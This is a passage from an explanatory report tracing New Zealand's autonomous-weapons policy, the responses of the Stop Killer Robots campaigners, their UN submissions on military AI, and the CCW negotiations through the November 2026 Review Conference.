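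In the announcement republished by Inside Government, Twyford called the prospect of machines deciding to take human life "abhorrent". He also said the policy would let New Zealand's forces keep working with key defence partners and let its technology companies develop AI for peaceful purposes. The government has kept to this middle course. RNZ's *New Zealand continues to call for ban on war robots* (2024) reports that it told the UN in May 2024 that a blanket ban would not be "constructive or gain broad support".

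The minute gives no reason for leaving out a national law. Such a law would have restricted New Zealand's forces and companies whatever its allies did, so the same concerns about defence partners and industry may explain the omission.

In 2022 MFAT set up a working group of officials and outside experts on autonomous weapons. MFAT chose the outside members from people who had expressed an interest and offered them a modest daily payment. The group's meetings are now paused.

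### How the campaigners responded

Hughes welcomed the policy within hours. The New Zealand Campaign to Stop Killer Robots reported that she was "impressed by the effort put into securing all-of-government and tech industry agreement" and that she called the result "a good basis to move forward". The campaign then named three weaknesses.

The campaign wanted a ban on weapons that target people. The government's proposed ban would not necessarily cover them, because a weapon could be predictable and controllable and still be built to find and kill people. The campaign considered using sensors and code to do this wrong in itself.

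The campaign also objected to the lack of any national law. It argued that states would need years to negotiate and adopt a treaty even once talks began, and that New Zealand could legislate without waiting for a treaty.

Finally, it feared that states eager to have the weapons would promote voluntary guidelines to delay a treaty. Cabinet had tried to guard against this by supporting such steps only "without prejudice to the future adoption of legally binding measures". That wording protects New Zealand's own position but can't stop other governments from preferring guidelines.

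Human Rights Watch was warmer, and presented the policy as the end of a long wait for New Zealand to "come off the fence". It agreed that a national ban had "serious merit" and deserved support from all parties, but did not criticise the policy for leaving it out. In arguing for a national law, the New Zealand campaign stressed how long a treaty would take, while Human Rights Watch thought such a law could raise awareness and give the international effort momentum.

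The two also differed on where to negotiate. Hughes's campaign called on New Zealand to help prepare a proposal for the CCW meetings that December, so that members could agree to start negotiating a treaty. Human Rights Watch thought the CCW had "served its time" after eight years of inconclusive talks. It preferred a separate process, like those that produced the treaties on landmines and cluster munitions, or negotiations through the UN General Assembly. The policy allowed either approach, since cabinet had agreed to work in the CCW and stay open to other opportunities.

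In *New Zealand to push for new international law*, the global coalition Stop Killer Robots applauds the "long standing efforts by campaigners in New Zealand" and says it looks forward to supporting the government's work on new law.

### How much credit the campaigners deserve

Both the minister and the campaigners said campaigning had mattered. Twyford thanked the international campaign for its "tireless work" in making the case for action, while Human Rights Watch pointed to eight years of pressure from the campaign's New Zealand wing. The government adopted the campaigners' main international demand, a binding treaty. But Human Rights Watch was praising its own allies, and ministers often thank campaigners when they announce something campaigners want.

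The petition can have played only a limited part in the new policy. Twyford said that a disarmament strategy launched earlier in 2021 had already signalled the new position, and he had been consulting for months before he received the petition. A parliamentary committee did not hear the campaign until 7 April 2022, more than four months after the government announced the policy, so parliament's examination of the petition cannot have produced it. Gathering signatures may have added to the pressure on the government.

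Having a minister who wanted to act probably made more difference. The campaign had made almost the same demands without success in 2018, when Winston Peters was the minister. Under Twyford, the same campaigners got a commitment to seek a treaty.

Defence and industry interests also clearly influenced the policy. The government accepted the campaigners' request for a treaty, which other states would have to agree to, but not their request for a national ban, which it could have put to parliament itself. Most likely, campaigners kept the issue under discussion and supplied much of the case for a treaty, Twyford got the government to adopt one as its goal, and the consultation with officials, allies and companies narrowed what the government would ask for.

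### The committee's report on the petition

The petition was still before parliament when the policy came out. Christian World Service wrote in October 2021 that the foreign affairs committee was considering it, but the New Zealand campaign says this committee received it only in June 2022. Until then it was with another committee that did not usually deal with disarmament, probably the new petitions committee.

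Charity Data's *Foreign Affairs, Defence and Trade*, a list of the Foreign Affairs, Defence and Trade Committee's publications, dates the committee's report to 31 October 2022. The campaign criticised the report on 23 December. The findings are known only from that criticism, which does not quote the report directly.

According to the campaign, the committee did not fully support national action, but said that national legislation and guidelines should accompany the international work. This went further than the government's policy, which did not mention national legislation. The campaign was disappointed because it saw little sign of international progress and wanted a New Zealand law in the meantime.

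The campaign also accused the committee of failing to point out the flaws in the government's policy, above all the missing ban on weapons that target people. It said the committee seemed in one passage to confuse autonomous search and rescue systems with autonomous weapons. It suggested that the petition's long stay with the other committee might be to blame. Killer robots had been on the foreign affairs committee's agenda since 2013, but the committee chose not to hear from the campaign about recent developments before reporting. The committee had given disarmament some attention, since Charity Data also lists its report on a disarmament briefing, dated a month earlier.

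Finally, the campaign made new requests, asking the government to add the missing ban to its policy, take a leading role in starting treaty negotiations, and work out how to keep New Zealand and New Zealanders from helping to develop or deploy the weapons. A year earlier it had asked New Zealand to help take a proposal to the CCW, but it now described the talks there as "clearly going nowhere". It said that more than 70 governments had called for binding law and that they might need a fast-track process like those for landmines and cluster munitions, as Human Rights Watch had argued in 2021.

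## 2023 to 2026: military AI, UN submissions and the treaty talks

On 23 and 24 February 2023 Costa Rica hosted the first regional conference of governments on autonomous weapons, and 33 Latin American and Caribbean states called for "the urgent negotiation" of a binding treaty. The New Zealand campaign, which two months earlier had called for a faster route to a treaty, thought governments might have found one.

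In *NZ Killer Robots Campaign Welcomes Major Step Forward* (2023), the New Zealand Campaign to Stop Killer Robots wrote that this "could well be the first step towards an accelerated diplomatic process". The campaign repeated the global coalition's praise for the 33 states and asked whether New Zealand would "finally act" on the policy it had adopted in November 2021. New Zealand officials had attended the conference, and *Regional Solidarity Crucial in Future Treaty Negotiations*, from Harvard Law School's International Human Rights Clinic, lists New Zealand among 13 observer countries from outside the region.

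Mary Wareham welcomed the same call in Geneva on 6 March, when she spoke at the next CCW meeting for Human Rights Watch (2023).

The conference also produced a new link between the two campaigns. Religious groups and individuals who met there formed an inter-faith group, and in May the Inter-faith Group of the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots (2023) called for a global ban on autonomous weapons that target people or that nobody can use with meaningful human control. Six of the 15 organisations that endorsed the statement were from New Zealand:

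- the New Zealand campaign itself
- Peace Movement Aotearoa
- Christian World Service
- the New Zealand Anglican Pacifist Fellowship
- Pax Christi Aotearoa
- St Andrew's on the Terrace, a Presbyterian church in Wellington

That is a large share for a small country, but it overstates the breadth of support. Peace Movement Aotearoa runs the campaign, and the next three groups on the list were already members. Only the church was not on the campaign's 2020 list of supporters.

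### The turn to military AI

The New Zealand campaign also began working on military AI in 2023, because the technology's "perils became increasingly obvious". Both the date and the reason come from the campaign's own account in an April 2025 submission by Peace Movement Aotearoa and Stop Killer Robots Aotearoa New Zealand. No announcement from 2023 has been found.

The change took the campaign beyond its original subject, to software that proposes targets for a person to approve.

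The campaign has sent its views to the UN Secretary-General at least twice since then, for a 2024 report on autonomous weapons and a 2025 report on military AI. According to the second submission, the campaign had argued in the first that growing autonomy in weapons threatened the foundations of human rights law and the laws of war.

In its submission of 11 April 2025, the campaign asked for one treaty to cover both subjects, having discussed the contents with its member and supporting groups. It ranked a ban on systems that target people above meaningful human control because it considered such targeting the main ethical issue. It saw human control as partly a practical way to ensure that somebody answers for an unlawful attack. States would also have to be open about how they had assessed any new or altered weapon with autonomous features.

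The campaign wanted the treaty to cover any system that automates important decisions about force. It described a range of harmful systems, from software that suggests targets to machines that select and attack them. Its main example was Gaza, where it said Israel's use of AI to suggest targets had led to "indiscriminate slaughter of civilians". It also wanted the rules to apply to police, border forces, prisons and other places of detention.

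That breadth would make the treaty harder to get. States had already spent more than a decade discussing autonomous weapons alone, and more of them use targeting software than use fully autonomous weapons. The CCW is also a treaty on the laws of war, so it would be poorly suited to rules for prisons. The campaign asked for a forum where UN agencies, the Red Cross and NGOs could participate actively, but did not name one.

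### Criticism of New Zealand's military ties

The campaign was hostile to the UN resolution that had invited its views, objecting that the sponsors included states that had armed Israel. It said "responsible AI in the military domain" was "surely an oxymoron", and that states building their own AI targeting systems were promoting the idea to undermine a binding treaty.

The campaign then turned to its own government, which in early 2024 had endorsed an American political declaration on the responsible military use of AI and autonomy. It said New Zealand did this "specifically to be compliant with US military doctrine". It linked the decision to closer integration with the armed forces of Australia and the United States, and quoted an aim from that week's Defence Capability Plan, a "combat capable force multiplier with enhanced lethality". It feared that countries without military AI would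 acquire it by merging their systems with those of allies that had it.

No government source found for this report gives this reason for endorsing the declaration. The endorsement also fits the 2021 policy, under which New Zealand supports declarations and norms while it seeks a treaty. Whatever the government's motive, the wider worry is that if New Zealand's forces come to rely on an ally's targeting software, a New Zealand minister will find it harder to restrict that software.

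### How the global coalition's submission differed

The global coalition, Stop Killer Robots, responded to the same request with its *Submission to the United Nations Secretary-General*. The two campaigns wrote separate submissions, whereas in May 2014 they had issued nearly the same press release. The submissions shared concerns and some vocabulary, including "digital dehumanisation", the reduction of people to data on which machines act.

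| Point | New Zealand campaign | Global coalition |
|---|---|---|
| Legal form | One treaty on autonomous weapons and military AI | A treaty on autonomous weapons, with other rules alongside it |
| Systems that target people | An explicit ban, as the starting point | "Red lines" against automated killing, with no explicit ban on these systems |
| AI that suggests targets | Covered by the same treaty | Strong norms now, and possibly further treaties |
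| Police, borders and prisons | Covered by the same treaty | General concern about civilian life, with no list of agencies |
| "Responsible" military AI | A way to undermine a treaty | Existing principles are "too weak and vague" |
| States criticised by name | Israel, the United States and New Zealand | Israel |

The two are closer on a ban than the table suggests. Stop Killer Robots reports that it told states in Geneva in March 2025 that a treaty should prohibit systems that target people. The request in the UN resolution was also mainly about military AI other than autonomous weapons, which may be why the global coalition did not set out its treaty demands in full.

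They did disagree about whether one treaty should cover all military uses of AI. The global coalition favoured a treaty limited to autonomous weapons, though its own submission contains a good argument for a broader one. The coalition pointed out that an army could connect target-suggesting software to a weapon and have the weapon strike every target the software suggested. It also thought that a strike with only nominal human approval was close to an autonomous one. The narrower treaty might therefore let armies carry on much as before. But governments could finish it without first agreeing on every other military use of AI. After so many years without negotiations on even autonomous weapons, the global coalition's approach looks more achievable.

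The global coalition also raised some dangers that the New Zealand campaign left out. It warned that AI could speed up fighting beyond human understanding, cause unwanted escalation and feed an arms race. It expected biased systems to do the most harm to people who already face discrimination. It also said many legal experts consider the use of facial recognition to identify people incompatible with human rights law.

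### The global coalition's wider mandate

In 2025 the global coalition formally extended its work to AI-enabled targeting, decision-support software and "the automation of harm by armed actors". Nicole van Rooijen, who became its executive director that January, said in the annual report that weak regulation was already contributing to harm in current wars. She thought work on related rules could build pressure for a treaty on autonomous weapons, which remained the main goal. One new theme was a "pipeline of harm", which begins when someone collects a person's data without consent and can end with an algorithm choosing that person as a target. The coalition also began to pay more attention to investors.

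The New Zealand campaign says it made a similar move two years earlier. No known source shows that this influenced the global decision, and the order of events is weak evidence that it did. Both organisations cited the reports from Gaza, which could have led them to the same conclusion separately. The global coalition also said it had been warning for years about automation bias, people's tendency to trust a machine's answer.

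### New Zealand's position at the UN

The policy of November 2021 outlasted the Labour-led government that adopted it. In 2023 New Zealand co-sponsored resolution 78/241, which stressed the urgent need to address the concerns that autonomous weapons raise, according to the Ministry of Foreign Affairs and Trade's *New Zealand submission to the Secretary-General of the United Nations* (2024). In that submission, made in May 2024, the government still sought binding prohibitions and regulation. It rejected a blanket ban, but RNZ quotes it as adding "at this time", which leaves room for it to change its position later.

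New Zealand kept to its 2021 aims in the Ministry of Foreign Affairs and Trade's *CCW Group of Governmental Experts on Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems*, a statement to the expert talks in Geneva. It wanted a ban on autonomous weapons that cannot comply with the laws of war and "appropriate regulation" for the rest. It still did not seek a ban on autonomous weapons that target people, which both campaigns want.

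New Zealand was also more patient with the CCW than its campaigners were. In November 2024 it told the other members that the treaty had "continued value" for setting rules on specific weapons, according to the Ministry of Foreign Affairs and Trade's *Meeting of High Contracting Parties to the UN Convention*.

New Zealand's support for negotiations became firmer in 2025. That September, Brazil told the CCW on behalf of 42 states, including New Zealand, that they were "ready to move ahead towards negotiations". They would start from the "rolling text", a draft that the chair of the expert group had been revising since 2024. Stop Killer Robots called it encouraging that states with different interests in the weapons could agree on this. Four more states had joined the statement by November.

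In its *2025 UNGA First Committee Cluster statement* (New Zealand Ministry of Foreign Affairs and Trade, 2025), made in New York that autumn, New Zealand described itself as "a main sponsor" of the next General Assembly resolution. The General Assembly adopted it in December as resolution 80/57, with 164 votes in favour. The resolution called on CCW members to finish the elements of a possible agreement "with a view to future negotiations".

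In October 2026, 163 states voted for that year's resolution. This was probably a rise rather than the slight fall it appears to be, since the fairer comparison is with the 156 votes that Stop Killer Robots recorded for the 2025 draft at the earlier committee stage. No record of New Zealand's 2026 vote has been found, though a vote against would have reversed three years of support.

### The last expert session

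The CCW's expert group finished its work on 4 September 2026, after 30 days of formal meetings over three years. It adopted a report by consensus, with a description of what counts as a lethal autonomous weapon and a statement that complying with the law requires "control and human judgment".

Several of the campaigners' demands were missing from the report, which states discussed the following week. The United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, an automatic transcript of that discussion, shows Brazil and Ireland regretting the loss of language on reliable, predictable and traceable weapons. The International Committee of the Red Cross said negotiators still had to decide whether to ban autonomous weapons that target people and whether to ban unpredictable ones. The New Zealand campaign had put the ban on weapons that target people at the top of its list,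 and the government had sought the ban on unpredictable weapons since 2021.

New Zealand told the meeting that it "would have preferred a stronger outcome in several areas" but considered the report a sufficient basis for negotiations. It asked for a clear mandate in November to negotiate an agreement made up of prohibitions and regulations, and still favoured a legally binding one. It said that renewing the group's existing mandate "would not be adequate" and that states could settle their remaining disagreements during the negotiations.

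This was very close to what the global coalition wanted. *Taking the next step, protecting humanity*, a briefing Stop Killer Robots published in August 2026, told states they "must mandate negotiations" at the Review Conference. It said armies were already deploying autonomous weapons, for example in Ukraine.

At the September session, Brazil also delivered a statement in favour of negotiations on behalf of 47 states. New Zealand was probably one of them, since it had belonged to the earlier group of 42, but a list of the 47 has not been found.

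Other governments objected. Russia said existing law was enough and that each state should decide how to keep control of its weapons. The United States wanted more time for legal and technical work. Singapore also hoped for binding rules, but argued that a treaty would hardly be effective if the states most able to build and use the weapons did not join.

### The Review Conference of November 2026

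The conference that reviews the CCW's work every few years opened in Geneva on 16 November 2026 and had to decide what would follow the expert report. By midweek, Stop Killer Robots had counted 98 of the 128 members as supporters of binding rules in *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*. No list of the 98 has been found, but New Zealand was very likely among them, given its September statement.

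*Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026), published in a pro-treaty newsletter, describes how little of this survived the consensus rule. A clear majority had backed a proposal to negotiate a binding protocol by 2028, and a dozen states wanted to finish within a year. By Thursday evening the text included "consider and formulate" as an alternative to "negotiate". On Friday night supporters gave up the word "protocol" and accepted an instrument with binding and non-binding elements. At about two in the morning the text still called for states to "negotiate" an instrument that included "prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both phrases, and both had been removed by half past three.

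The members finally agreed on Saturday 21 November to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument". They left its legal status open.

News reports gave different but accurate accounts of the result. The Brussels Times, in *UN reaches agreement at conference on 'killer robots'* (2026), reported that states had agreed to start drafting an international instrument over the next two years. Stanciuc (2026), in *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’*, wrote that the talks had ended without a treaty mandate and would continue until 2028. The CCW has moved forward a little, because the new mandate is to produce an instrument, while the old one was to formulate "elements of an instrument". But New Zealand had asked for negotiations, for prohibitions and regulations, and preferably for a binding result, and the conference promised none of these.

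The global coalition treated the outcome as a setback. Løvold quotes van Rooijen as saying that armies were already using the technology and that delaying a binding treaty "puts civilians and humanity at risk". Human Rights Watch called the results "disappointing".

Searches for this report found no statement by New Zealand at the conference and no reaction from the New Zealand campaign. Either may exist, because the states did much of their bargaining in private and the campaign publishes much of its news on Facebook.

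Løvold concluded that governments that want rules must now look outside the CCW. In 2025, the global coalition had already urged states to start negotiations "with all those who are willing to do so". The New Zealand campaign had wanted such a process since 2022, and the government's policy allows New Zealand to join one in any credible forum. Joining would probably be a harder decision than the country's earlier votes at the UN, because it could mean writing rules without the United States while New Zealand's forces work more closely with American ones.

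### Signs of activity in New Zealand

It is unclear how active the New Zealand campaign still is. In June 2026, the latest campaign statement listed on Scoop was the release of 27 February 2023. Before that, the campaign had posted at least one release there in most years since 2018. Scoop's list does not include what the campaign publishes on its own website or social media, so the campaign may still be active but no longer using Scoop.

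The UN submissions show that the campaign was still consulting its members and following defence policy closely in April 2025. No record has been found of a public event, petition or joint day of action in New Zealand since 2023. No New Zealand member of parliament was among the 41 politicians, from eight countries, who signed the global coalition's parliamentary pledge in 2025.

Peace Movement Aotearoa, at least, was still signing international appeals in 2026. It was among more than 70 signatories to Pax Christi International's *Joint Interfaith Statement on 2026 NPT* (2026), published in May, about the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty.
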